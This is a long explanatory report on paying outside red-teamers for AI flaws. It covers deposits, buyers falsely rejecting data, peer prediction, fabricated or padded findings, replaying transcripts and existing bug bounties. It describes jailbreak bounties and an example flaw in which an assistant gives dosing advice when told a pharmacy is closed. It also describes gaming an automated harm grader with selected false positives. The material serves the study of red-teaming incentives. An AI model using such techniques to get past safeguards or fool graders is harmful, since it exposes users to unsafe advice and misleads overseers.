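The buyer can also check less by paying everyone a minimum. If every contributor receives at least $1,000 without a check, the buyer only has to ensure that lying earns no more than $1,000 on average, and checking 75% of the $4,000 claims is enough even with no deposit. But the buyer then overpays everyone whose data are worth less than $1,000. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule satisfying their conditions can reduce both the checking and the overpayment. For the distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college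 admissions test, they calculate that checking 20% of students would keep the average excess below 5% of the grade. However, they assume a fixed set of participants, and a data buyer that paid every contributor at least $1,000 would soon attract many more.

These results require a test that always reveals the truth. If the test is noisy, a low result does not prove that the contributor lied, and honest contributors will sometimes suffer for it. Meir and colleagues therefore require only that honest people do not lose on average. One of their rules, scaled to claims of up to $4,000, works as follows:

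- The buyer checks each claim with a probability equal to the claim divided by $4,000.
- If it does not check, it pays the claim plus $1,000.
- If it does check, it pays twice the measured value minus $3,000.

An honest contributor with data worth $3,200 is checked 80% of the time. If the test measures the value accurately, the contributor receives $3,400, but if it puts the value at $1,200, the contributor owes the buyer $600. Over many sales, the average payment is $3,560. Meir and colleagues conjecture that if the buyer can never collect money from contributors, no rule does better than a mixture of checking everyone and paying everyone the maximum.

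### Bans and new names

A ban works like a deposit equal to the profit a contributor would have made from future sales. If A expects five more sales at a profit of $1,000 each, being caught costs it $5,000 on top of the lost payment. The threat does little to deter the nurse, who may sell only once, and even less to deter somebody who can come back under another name.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed communities in which anyone can change names for free. Strangers meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat, and everyone can see a name's history but not who is behind it. If people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium brings much more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment at first. A data buyer could do the same by asking newcomers for larger deposits or paying them less. This penalises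 honest newcomers, because nobody can tell them apart from cheats who have just changed their names.

An entry fee would let the buyer trust newcomers at once, but Friedman and Resnick point out that it also excludes people who have little to gain from joining. That would include the bookkeeper with one incident to report. Friedman and Resnick instead propose a certificate that gives each person a single pseudonym for a given field, with no link to their real name. Contributors can then stay anonymous, but anyone who is banned can't return under a new pseudonym.

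*Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (Mano, Sugiyama and Hayashi, 2026) simulates a market with 100 sellers, about 30 of them fraudulent, in which buyers notice only 30% of the bad data they buy. Good data are worth 1 to a buyer and bad data cost it 2. Buyers who relied on their own experience lost an average of 0.21 per round. They gained 0.54 when a certifier checked data before each sale, shared records of fraud and verified identities. Without the identity checks, the gain fell to 0.48 if a fifth of banned sellers returned under new names, and to 0.30 if all of them did. Mano and colleagues did not calibrate the simulation with real data, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

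### The buyer can call good data bad

Suppose A delivers its 10 findings, which are worth $7,000 to the buyer, at a price of $4,000. An honest buyer gains $3,000. A buyer that falsely declares the findings useless gains $7,000 and also keeps A's deposit. The deposit, which is meant to deter dishonest contributors, therefore gives the buyer another reason to lie.

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk avoid this problem by assuming that the funder never benefits from imposing a penalty. Hu and colleagues let the buyer keep data that fail the test. They note that when the test is accurate, their results would be nearly the same if the buyer discarded failed data and bought elsewhere. A statistician can delete a file of ratings, but a developer that has read the nurse's conversations will still know which questions led its assistant to give dosing advice.

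A would break even if the developer wrongly rejected its work a quarter of the time, so it will not sell if it expects a higher rate. But A would have trouble learning the actual rate, because the developer can always say that it already had the findings. This is often true, and A has no way to check.

This is a version of a paradox that Arrow described in 1962. He wrote that information's "value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", by which time he has in effect acquired it for nothing. Paying after evaluation solves half of this problem, since the buyer no longer has to agree on a total payment before it knows what the data are worth. But the buyer already has the data when payment is due.

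Arrow saw that the paradox would disappear if sellers kept enforceable rights over the use of their information. He doubted that any law could fully protect those rights, because using information productively tends to reveal it. Without such rights, he expected a buyer to rely on the average value of similar information in the past. A buyer who does this buys too much of some information and too little of the rest.

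### A buyer that knows more than the seller

A buyer can also exploit what it knows without breaking any promise. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) calls this a "verification trap". In its model, an AI developer buys text for pretraining, the stage when a language model learns from a very large collection of data. The developer can run experiments that show exactly how useful a dataset is, while the dataset's owner has only a rough idea.

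If the developer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it offers only the cost of supplying the data, whether the data are good or bad. The owner therefore learns nothing about quality from the offer, and accepts because it would earn no more by refusing.

Owners who set their own prices do better, but the developer can still buy only the datasets priced below their value. Suppose good data are worth $7,000 to it and poor data $1,000, half of all datasets are good, and each owner's guess about quality is right 75% of the time. An owner who charges the expected value will ask for $5,500 after an optimistic guess and $2,500 after a pessimistic one. The developer turns down all the poor data, which cost more than they are worth. It gains $1,500 on good data from an optimistic owner and $4,500 on good data from a pessimistic one. Only one dataset in eight is both good and held by a pessimistic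 owner, but with 10 owners there is a 74% chance of finding at least one. He et al. warn that this selective buying may discourage people from producing good data in the long run.

The nurse is in a similar position, because the developer knows which findings it already has and she does not. With a price per measured unit, she would receive the same rate for every finding that counted, even if she had underestimated her work, but this protects her only if the buyer counts honestly.

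### Outside evaluators and escrow

An independent evaluator could do the counting, or could recheck some of the buyer's rejections. Suppose it rechecks a random share a of them, and a buyer that rejected good data must pay the price P plus a fine F. False rejection then gains the buyer (1 − a)P − aF on average, which is zero when

F = P × (1 − a) ÷ a.

At a price of $4,000, the fine has to be $36,000 if the evaluator rechecks a tenth of rejections and $12,000 if it rechecks a quarter. The fine can be much smaller if contributors can demand a recheck, because those with good data usually will. Contributors with bad data might too, unless whoever loses has to pay for the recheck.

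The evaluator needs access to the version of the assistant that the contributor tested, and it needs to know what the developer had already found. The developer could lodge a dated list of its findings with the evaluator before each delivery, so that it could not later claim it already knew what the contributor reported. Few developers would want such a list outside the company, because it would be very sensitive.

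He et al. expect outside certification to reduce the developer's advantage, because owners with a better idea of quality would set better prices. But an evaluator hired by the developer may be too strict, and one that works closely with red-teamers may be too generous. Letina, Liu and Netzer (2020), in *Delegating Performance Evaluation*, show that when a reviewer may favour the people under review by an unknown amount, the best contract is a contest with a fixed set of prizes.

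A fixed pool limits cheating by the buyer as well. Suppose the buyer sets aside $8,000 for A and B to share in proportion to their findings. If the buyer refuses to count some of A's findings, it saves nothing, because the money goes to B. It could still cheat by inventing a third firm and awarding it a share. Each firm's income also depends on how many findings the other delivers, so neither can decide whether to take part by considering only its own cost and quality.

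In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the sale is complete. This guarantees that the buyer can pay. It can also keep the buyer from delaying payment indefinitely, if the contract releases the money to the contributor unless the buyer rejects the data within, say, 30 days. The third party can hold a deposit from the contributor as well. But if the buyer gets the price back whenever it reports a failure, escrow doesn't stop it from falsely rejecting the data.

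### Giving the withheld money away

The escrow holder could instead send the $4,000 to a charity when the buyer rejects the data. The buyer then pays $4,000 whatever it says about A's findings, so it has no financial reason to lie. Mezzetti's mechanism in the previous section used the same device. Forfeited deposits would have to go to the charity too, or the buyer would still profit from rejecting good data.

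As in Mezzetti's mechanism, the payment then gives the buyer no reason to evaluate carefully, but a developer still has to find out which flaws are real before it can fix them.

For the two parties, the arrangement wastes money. If the buyer wrongly rejects 10% of good data, $400 of every $4,000 goes to charity on average instead of to honest contributors. MacLeod (2003), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, found that when pay depends on the employer's own judgement, the best contract varies pay less than when others can verify performance. A data buyer might likewise pay most of the price for any serious delivery and make only the rest depend on its evaluation, but that would pay more for worthless submissions that look serious.

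Lang (2023) explains that both parties will also try to renegotiate once the evaluation is in, because neither wants the money to go to an outsider. Suppose A and the buyer would agree to split the $4,000 equally after a rejection. The buyer can then save $2,000 by rejecting good data, and A can expect only $2,000 for work that cost it $3,000.

An escrow holder that pays the charity immediately and accepts no new instructions would prevent this, but not a secret deal before the verdict. A seller of worthless data might offer the buyer $1,000 to approve the data, and the buyer would be better off accepting, since it would otherwise lose the whole $4,000.

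### Inspection inside sealed hardware

The problem would largely go away if the buyer could examine the data without keeping them. Stephenson and colleagues propose doing this with AI agents inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading its contents.

The seller's agent brings the information into this environment, and the buyer's agent brings a budget. The buyer's agent inspects all of the information, and the two agents bargain over a price. If they agree, the program releases the payment and the information at the same time. If they do not, it deletes the session, so a buyer that rejects good data cannot keep it.

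In the model, the agents split the gain from trade equally. Suppose A's findings are worth $7,000 to the developer but $1,400 to A if there is no deal. The gain from trade is $5,600, so A receives $1,400 + $2,800 = $4,200. Without the sealed environment, the model predicts no sale, because the developer would take whatever A disclosed without paying.

AI agents make mistakes, but the buyer's budget caps any overpayment, and the seller's agent refuses offers that are too low. In an example where the information is worth at most 1, the buyer still gains on average with pricing errors of up to 0.6, compared with 0.4 without a budget cap.

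The hardware is a more serious worry. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, so that k of them would have to conspire to steal it. If each breach has an independent chance d of being detected, and detection brings a penalty C, theft does not pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

k × C × (1 − (1 − d)^k) ÷ (1 − d)^k.

With a 50% chance of detection, one provider can protect a secret worth as much as the penalty, and three can protect one worth 21 times as much. (An earlier line of the derivation uses a different chance of detection, under which adding providers would weaken the protection.) The calculation fails if a single flaw in a widely used chip opens all three environments. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), a follow-up paper, also notes that the guarantees depend on the security of both the hardware and the program running on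 it.

Another approach is for the seller to prove cryptographically that the information has some property without revealing the information. Stephenson and colleagues give two reasons why this is often not enough. First, the buyer has to know which properties to ask about. A buyer who wants a forklift may be satisfied by a proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, but that could also be true of an elephant. Second, the proof may reveal too much. If the nurse proves that a short conversation in Portuguese can make the assistant give firm dosing advice, the developer knows where to look for the flaw.

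For red-teaming data, the sealed environment would need a working copy of the assistant, the developer's list of known flaws, and an agent that can judge whether a finding is new. The agent could still be wrong, but it would judge the findings before the sale. The buyer could then measure the quality of all three firms' transcripts before holding the auction with critical payments, which requires known quality.

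However, all three firms would have to finish their work before the auction. By then A has spent its $3,000 whether it wins or not, so the lowest price it would accept may be close to zero, and the same is true of B and C. If they honestly reported what it costs them to sell, the price would fall towards zero too. Firms that foresee this will not start the work unless the buyer promises a minimum price in advance.

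## Can the buyer tell real data from invented data?

A promised minimum price would also attract people who invent their data. Fabrication is harder to catch than an exaggerated claim about real data. If B promises 12 findings and delivers eight, the buyer can find the shortfall by counting. But a contributor who makes up data can invent enough findings to match the promise.

In the auction of Hu and colleagues, the buyer tests a quality claim by estimating the variance of the delivered ratings. Rating firm D could claim a variance of 8 and invent 800 ratings with that variance around a plausible average. The ratings would pass the test, and D would collect $10,000 without rating any replies. The buyer would mistake D's guess at the average for a precise estimate.

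### Why honesty cannot be a dominant strategy

Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, studied a market where buyers want to know the mean of a normal distribution with known variance. A broker knows what each sample costs each contributor and asks them to collect a certain number. Contributors can collect fewer samples than asked, or none, and submit any numbers they like. The broker pays them from the buyers' money, based only on the submissions.

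They prove that this market has no nontrivial DSIC mechanism. If every contributor has a dominant strategy, it is to collect nothing.

The proof relies on how much a dominant strategy demands. It must be best even when every other contributor has collected nothing and is submitting invented numbers. Suppose that D is in this situation and that its best plan is to collect n ratings at a cost of c each. The other submissions contain no information about the true mean, so D's average payment depends only on the distribution its own numbers come from. Let g(m) be that average payment when the distribution has mean m. D does not know the true mean, and Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy judge each plan by its worst case, so collecting is worth

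(lowest value of g) − c·n.

But D could pick any m, have a computer draw n numbers with that mean, and submit those. This earns g(m), which is at least the lowest value of g, and costs nothing. Inventing the data therefore leaves D at least c·n better off than collecting them, so collecting was not D's best plan.

The argument also applies to a contributor that cares about its average result and has beliefs about the mean. If it draws m from those beliefs before generating the numbers, its expected payment is the same as for real data.

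### Two contributors who check each other

Honesty can still be a Nash equilibrium, even with only two contributors. Suppose the broker wants 101 ratings. D's ratings cost $4 each and its rival E's cost $6.25, and both sets of ratings have a variance of 16. The mechanism has four steps.

1. The broker asks D, the cheapest contributor, for 100 ratings, E, the second cheapest, for one, and everyone else for none.
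2. D and E submit their ratings.
3. The broker compares D's average with E's single rating.
4. If a contributor has submitted the right number of ratings, the broker pays its costs, a share of the surplus and an allowance. It then deducts a penalty proportional to the squared gap between the two averages.

The allowance equals the penalty that an honest contributor should expect, so the two cancel out on average.

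The size of the penalty gives D a reason to collect all 100 ratings. The penalty rate is D's cost per rating times the square of the number requested, divided by the variance, or 4 × 100² ÷ 16 = $2,500 per squared point. If D collects n ratings, the expected squared error of their average is 16/n, which adds $40,000/n to D's expected penalty. Collecting the ratings costs $4n. Together, these amounts come to $800 for 100 ratings and $1,000 for either 50 or 200. If E is honest, changing the ratings before submitting them would only increase the expected gap.

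Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy also prove that no other mechanism can do better in an equilibrium with honest submissions. At least two contributors must collect data, since a lone collector could invent everything, and the cheapest way to involve a second one is to buy a single sample from it. The market's maximum profit is therefore lower than it would be if contributors were honest without any incentive. The reduction equals the difference between the two contributors' costs per sample, which is $2.25 in this example.

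The payments would be hard to accept in practice, though. A single rating is so noisy that the expected squared gap is about 16, which makes D's allowance $40,400 for work that costs it $400. If the two averages differ by two points, D pays a $10,000 penalty and keeps the rest of the allowance. If they differ by eight, the penalty is $160,000 and D owes the broker more than $100,000. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy allow such negative payments, but note that contributors with equal costs can share the work evenly to make payments vary less. Sharing looks worthwhile here even with unequal costs, because asking D for 51 ratings and E for 50 would cost an extra $110 but reduce the standard deviation of D's payment from about $57,000 to about $580.

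The mechanism also works only if contributors know nothing about the mean before they start. D might be able to guess it from published results or by having a language model rate the replies. Honest work costs D $800, including the ratings and the part of the penalty due to its own error. A guess that typically misses by e points costs D $2,500 × e², which is less than $800 if e is below about 0.57. A hundred real ratings typically miss by 0.4, so D would sometimes prefer to submit a guess that is less accurate than the data the buyer ordered.

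Collusion would defeat the mechanism, because the gap between the averages is the only evidence of fabrication. If D and E agree to report an average of 3, the gap is zero, so D keeps its whole $40,400 allowance and is reimbursed for 100 ratings it never made. One person who owns both firms could do the same. D could also do this without E's cooperation if it found out E's rating and submitted 100 numbers with that average.

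The broker must also know everyone's costs. A buyer of red-teaming data faces contributors who can misreport both their costs and their data, a case Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy leave to future work.

### Paying for agreement

Comparing contributors with one another is the basis of peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005. The buyer cannot observe the truth, but two people who observe the same thing should give related answers. In an example from *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025), two people label an image. Each gains a point if their labels match and loses one if they do not. An honest labeller earns 0.54 points on average, a lazy one 0, and a lying one −0.74. (These figures fit labellers who see the right answer 90% of the time and for whom looking costs 0.1 points of effort.)

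Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, extended the idea from single answers to whole datasets. They pay each contributor for the information its data share with everyone else's. Suppose the buyer thinks an assistant is equally likely to be "leaky" or "tight". A's transcripts, if genuine, would make the buyer 90% sure that it is leaky. B's will make the buyer 80% sure one way or the other. A's score is the logarithm of

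sum over both possibilities of P(possibility, given A's data) × P(possibility, given B's data) ÷ P(possibility).

This sum is the factor by which seeing A's data changes the probability of B's. It is 1.48 if B's data also suggest that the assistant is leaky, and 0.52 if they suggest that it is tight. To avoid negative payments, the buyer rescales the scores so that the lowest possible score earns nothing and the highest earns a full share of the budget, say $4,000. The table shows what A can expect to earn if B is honest.

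| What A's submission suggests | Average score | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% likely to be leaky (true) | 0.12 | $2,990 |
| Certainly leaky | 0.11 | $2,960 |
| Equally likely to be leaky or tight | 0 | $2,644 |
| 90% likely to be tight | −0.38 | $1,542 |

Reporting the evidence honestly pays best, and exaggerating it, for instance by submitting many copies of the same transcripts, costs A about $30. But someone who has done no testing can collect $2,644 by submitting invented transcripts that favour neither possibility. A's testing costs $3,000, so A would lose $10 by doing the work honestly.

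Chen, Shen and Zheng acknowledge this weakness. They assume that contributors already hold their data, so their model leaves out the cost of collecting it, and they don't allow negative payments. As a result, a person with no data can earn money, and can earn more by opening several accounts. The buyer could subtract $2,644 from every payment, but then honest contributors would sometimes owe the buyer money.

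The guarantee also requires that the buyer can verify identities and knows what any dataset implies about the assistant, and that the datasets are independent once the truth is known. If A and B both copied their attacks from the same online forum, their transcripts would agree for a reason unrelated to how leaky the assistant is.

### Testing whether data look like everyone else's

*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng et al., 2025) assumes much less about how the data is distributed. It adapts the Cramér–von Mises test, which compares two samples by the share of each that falls below various values.

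To evaluate D, the buyer picks one rating at random from the other contributors' data, say a 6. It then uses D's data to forecast what share of the others' remaining ratings are 6 or below. If the forecast is 70% and the true share is 64%, D's loss is 0.06² = 0.0036, and a larger loss means a smaller payment. The buyer's formula assumes D's data are real and makes the best possible forecast from them, so changing the data can only make the forecast worse on average. Adding more real data improves the forecast.

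Honesty is then an exact Nash equilibrium, provided that the buyer knows in advance how likely each possible distribution is. Clinton and colleagues also have a simpler version for buyers who do not know this. It replaces the ideal forecast with the share observed in D's data, topped up with some of the other contributors' data. Honesty becomes an approximate equilibrium, in which lying can reduce the loss by at most

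¼ × (1/n + 1/m),

where n is the size of the topped-up sample and m is the size of the sample that the buyer compares it with. With 1,000 items in each, this is 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For text and images, a neural network first turns each item into a list of numbers, and the buyer runs the test on each number in the list. In one experiment, a contributor doubled its collection of sentences by adding imitations written by a small language model, Llama 3.2-1B. The contributor's average loss rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011 when it started with 500 real sentences, and from 0.00003 to 0.0005 when it started with 2,500. In a similar experiment, adding generated pictures of flowers also raised the loss. Standard statistical tests detected these fakes too, but in a simulation with yes-or-no data, each of the three standard tests rewarded at least one kind of fabrication.

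The fabricator in these experiments used a weak model and did not try to beat the test. A determined fabricator could generate many more sentences than it needed and keep those that best matched the real ones. If the other contributors are honest, the theory still limits how much more it could earn this way than by submitting its own real data, but someone with no real data might accept a slightly lower payment.

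For red-teaming, a bigger difficulty is that these methods require all the contributors' data to come from the same distribution. The nurse's Portuguese conversations would look strange next to transcripts from three English-speaking security firms, so she would be paid less. The buyer wants findings that nobody else has, but these methods pay most for data that the other submissions would have predicted. They suit a survey of how often an assistant misbehaves much better than a search for new flaws.

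### Agreeing on nothing

People paid by peer prediction can always settle on an uninformative equilibrium, like the two reviewers who both write "low" on every finding. In the labelling example, two people who always answer "cat" earn one point each, nearly twice what honest labellers earn.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, explain why clever scoring does not reliably solve this. If students who grade one another's essays all judge by length or spelling, their grades agree even though nobody has read the essays. A scoring rule that uses only the reports, and does not know in advance how honest grades are distributed, cannot distinguish this agreement from agreement between honest grades. They prove that no such rule can guarantee that honesty rewards everyone at least as well as every other equilibrium.

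Language models make this kind of coordination easier. Two firms that use the same model to rate an assistant's replies may agree closely without any contact.

Other results limit how well a buyer can steer contributors towards honesty:

- Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, show for a large class of mechanisms that honesty can never pay strictly more than all the equilibria in which people swap labels consistently, for example by writing "low" whenever they mean "high".
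- If contributors can compare what they saw before they report, no payment rule makes honesty strictly best, according to *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014).
- *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes a market in which uninformative equilibria still exist but pay nothing, so they are at least less tempting.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues mention several in which participants answered honestly and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) cites an experiment in which people were honest more often when they were paid a fixed amount than when they were paid through peer prediction.

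Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler approach. With some probability, a trusted evaluator also grades the essay, and the student's reward depends on agreeing with that evaluator. Otherwise the student receives a fixed sum. Each student's pay doesn't depend on what the others report, so honesty can be a dominant strategy. They also prove that this approach needs fewer trusted grades than combining trusted grades with peer prediction, under a condition met by all the applicable peer-prediction methods they know of. Under the combined approach, students who coordinate earn the full reward for agreement whenever the trusted evaluator doesn't check, so checks must be frequent enough to offset that gain as well.

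### Replaying a transcript

A red-team transcript often allows this kind of check. Suppose the nurse invents a seventh conversation in which the assistant recommends a dose. The developer can send the same messages to the same version of the assistant. If the assistant keeps declining to answer, the finding fails the check. If it recommends a dose, the flaw is real, even though the nurse never had the conversation.

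The impossibility theorem therefore does not apply to flaws that the buyer can replay. Its proof assumes that the contributors' submissions are the only evidence of the truth. Replaying a flaw gives the buyer its own evidence, and an invented response fails this check whatever the other contributors do. A price per reproduced finding can then keep its DSIC guarantee, as long as the buyer reports the results honestly.

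Randomness in the assistant's answers does little to help a seller who invents data. The earlier check requires five successes in ten attempts, and a prompt that works 2% of the time would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing it.

Replaying a conversation confirms only that the assistant can respond that way. If the nurse deleted 20 of her 34 harmless conversations, the failure rate would appear to be 30% instead of 15%, and all six failures would still replay. She could also have invented the user's side of every conversation. That wouldn't matter to a developer that wants to fix the flaw, but it would matter to one that wants to learn how patients actually ask about medicines.

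### When replay is not possible

An outside buyer usually can't run a model once its developer has retired it. The developer may have kept a copy, but the finding could have depended on a web page or connected tool that has since changed. If the nurse used the developer's own service, its logs might still show that the conversation took place. Without such records, the buyer again faces the market that Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy describe.

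Private deployments have the same problem while the model is still in use. A hospital might run the assistant with its own instructions and patient records, which it cannot share with the developer. If the hospital reports that the assistant mixed up two patients, the developer could try to reproduce the error in a similar set-up, but failing to do so would not prove that the hospital invented it. Comparing the report with another hospital's would help only if both used the assistant in a similar way.

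Replay cannot establish severity, even when it works perfectly. The developer can confirm that its assistant recommends the dose, but not the nurse's opinion that a layperson might well act on it.

The buyer could ask several nurses to grade each finding and pay them for agreeing, but they might all write "high" whenever a reply mentions an overdose. Even without such a shortcut, paying for agreement can make the grades less accurate. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) considers graders who see many degrees of quality but can report only "high" or "low". If "high" is slightly more common, a grader with a borderline case is more likely to match the others by writing "high". This makes "high" more common still, and the graders can end up giving every case the same grade.

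The trusted evaluator of Gao and colleagues would work better here. Suppose reading a conversation carefully takes $5 worth of a grader's time and raises the chance of agreeing with an experienced clinician from 50% to 80%. If the grader earns a $50 bonus for agreement whenever the clinician also grades the case, careful reading is worthwhile when the clinician grades at least a third of cases, since ⅓ × $50 × 0.3 = $5. However, the clinician is only giving an opinion about what users would do, and honest graders will learn to predict that opinion, including its mistakes.

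### Near-copies and findings made for the grader

Replay does not stop contributors from padding a batch with paraphrases of one weakness, and AI makes this very easy. Suppose the nurse found that the assistant recommends doses when a user says the pharmacy is closed. A language model could write 1,000 versions of this request in a few minutes, with different drugs and excuses, and most of them might work.

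The buyer could fix the flaw and then replay all 1,000 versions. Those that no longer work probably had the same cause, so the buyer would pay for them as one finding. This delays payment, and the count depends on how good the fix is. If the buyer merely blocks the words "pharmacy is closed", hundreds of versions will still work and look like separate flaws.

Bulk submissions also cost much less to make than to check. If each version costs the nurse one cent to make and the developer $2 to replay and grade, she can spend $10 on 1,000 versions that cost the developer $2,000 to check. A $2 deposit on each version would make her choose more carefully which ones to submit.

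Contributors may also tailor their data to the buyer's test. Chen, Shen and Zheng warn that if a buyer scores data on a biased test set, contributors have a reason to bias their data in the same direction. For red-teaming, the equivalent of the test set may be an automated grader that decides whether a response is harmful.

Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and a contributor has access to a similar grader. For $100, the contributor generates 10,000 harmless prompts, finds about 200 whose responses its grader flags, and submits only those. When the buyer replays them, the assistant gives much the same responses and the buyer's grader makes the same mistakes. At $400 per finding, the buyer would owe $80,000 for false findings. Repeating the test would not expose the problem, but a person who read 20 of the transcripts would quickly notice it.

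A secret test is harder to pass with invented data. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) mentions a method that scores each contributor's data against a validation set the organiser holds back. But a contributor that sells to the same buyer repeatedly learns something about the hidden test from every payment, so the buyer would have to keep changing it.

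## How do AI developers pay outside red-teamers now, and would an auction do better?

AI developers mostly pay outside red-teamers through bounties and contests. The developer announces a price or prize in advance, the red-teamers do the work at their own expense, and the developer then decides how much each submission earns. Red-teamers do not bid in any of the bounties and contests described below.

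OpenAI's first bounty programme, opened in 2023, offered up to $20,000 for ordinary security bugs but excluded flaws in how its models behave. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that such flaws "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI now has three bounty programmes, two of which pay for some of these flaws.

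### OpenAI's three bounties

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty began in March 2026 and is open to the public. It mainly covers harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its account restrictions. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top reward of $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem submitted with clear steps for fixing it. OpenAI reviews the submissions itself and sets each reward at its discretion.

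Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, are out of scope, as are general breaches of content policy with no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. OpenAI may still reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. The nurse's six conversations about dosing might qualify, but she could not know whether they would before spending two weekends on them.

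The Security Bug Bounty pays much more. A critical vulnerability in a core product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). An exceptional one can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI increases the base reward for high-quality reports because a reliable demonstration of the bug saves its engineers work. A five-tier loyalty scheme gives larger bonuses to researchers in the higher tiers, so they have more to lose if they are banned or start again under a new name.

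When OpenAI announced these rates in November 2026, it applied them to reports it had not yet paid for and promised to top up rewards from the previous 30 days. Both policies give researchers less reason to hold back a finding in the hope of a higher price.

The third programme pays for "universal" jailbreaks, which are single prompts that get a model to answer every question in a fixed set about biological risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed on all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but cut the number of questions to five. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. It did not specify in that announcement whether only the first success earns the full amount.

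Entrants to the biology programme must apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Because the questions are fixed, OpenAI has less room for judgement than it would with a severity scale, although smaller awards for partial success are still at its discretion.

### What other developers accept

Google publishes a table of maximum rewards for each type of bug, and its own security engineers decide what a report earns. In 2023 it paid 632 researchers from 68 countries, and most reports do not lead it to identify any bug in a product (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*).

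These programmes cover fewer kinds of flaws than a red-teamer might find. Longpre and colleagues note that Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty, and sends reports of content violations elsewhere. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports through the bounty platform HackerOne, but its form covers only vulnerabilities in its own systems. Many of the AI researchers consulted for the FLARE-AI survey did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

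Flaws that affect several developers' models are a further problem, because each programme covers only its own company's systems. Suppose a flaw costs $3,000 to find and is worth $2,000 to each of three developers. No developer would pay enough on its own, even though the flaw is worth $6,000 to the three together. A researcher could collect the full $6,000 by reporting it to all three, but only if each programme accepts that kind of flaw. An auction run by one developer would have the same problem.

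FLARE-AI would make it easier to report to several organisations. Its form has only six required fields, accepts any kind of flaw or incident, and can send one report to several developers and databases. The developers would still have to decide who pays for the report.

### Contests and contracts

Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, found five programmes that paid outsiders to look for bias in AI systems. All five were contests, in which entrants compete for a fixed set of prizes. The prize pools the researchers could identify ranged from $7,000 to $24,000.

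Twitter held the first of these contests in 2021, to find harms in the program it had used to crop images. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter, and entrants had one week. Four judges scored the entries, and five winners shared $7,000, with $3,500 going to first place. If 50 people had each spent the week on an entry, they would have earned $140 on average. In 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in a contest to find flaws in gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download.

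A contest's scoring formula also affects which problems entrants look for. Twitter's judges gave more points for harms that affected more users. Kucenko and colleagues cite a criticism by the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, that this discouraged entrants from looking for biases against smaller groups, such as trans people.

Under a contract, the developer pays for the work whether or not it turns up any flaws. This protects the contributor from bad luck, but the developer has to choose somebody competent and check that they make an effort. Developers also work directly with chosen firms. In November 2026, OpenAI announced an exercise in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral would work alongside OpenAI's staff, using its models to test its defences.

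### A bounty does not need anyone's cost

Firms don't report their costs under a bounty, so they can't misreport them. If the developer pays $450 for every finding that passes its review, firm A can earn $4,500 from ten findings that cost it $3,000, so it should do the work whatever the other firms do. B would earn $3,600 for work that costs $3,200, so it should take part too. C would earn $2,250 for work that costs $2,500, so it should stay out.

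The $4,500 works as A's critical payment, except that the developer has chosen the cut-off itself instead of taking it from a rival's bid.

The dominant strategy depends on the developer paying a fixed price for every valid finding. One difference in actual bounties is that they generally do not reward someone who rediscovers a known flaw, as Kucenko and colleagues note. If A expects B to report four of its findings first, A can count on only six payments, or $2,700, and should stay out.

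Second, contributors can't infer much about what they will receive from a maximum of $7,500. At Google, the average reward for a severe bug in 2023 and early 2024 was about $2,300, while the highest posted reward was $31,337. A contributor has to guess how the reviewers will grade a finding and whether someone else has already reported it.

### When does an auction save money?

An auction helps most when the developer does not know what the work should cost. Suppose the developer wants one batch of ten findings that it values at $7,000, and each interested firm's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $2,000 to $6,000. The developer can offer a fixed price and choose at random among the firms that accept, or it can hold a second-price auction with a ceiling of $4,500. Either way, it chooses the firm before the work begins and knows that the firm will deliver.

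| Interested firms | Best fixed price | Developer's average gain at that price | Developer's average gain from the auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,500 | $1,560 | $1,560 |
| 2 | $4,000 | $2,250 | $2,470 |
| 10 | $2,930 | $3,780 | $4,270 |

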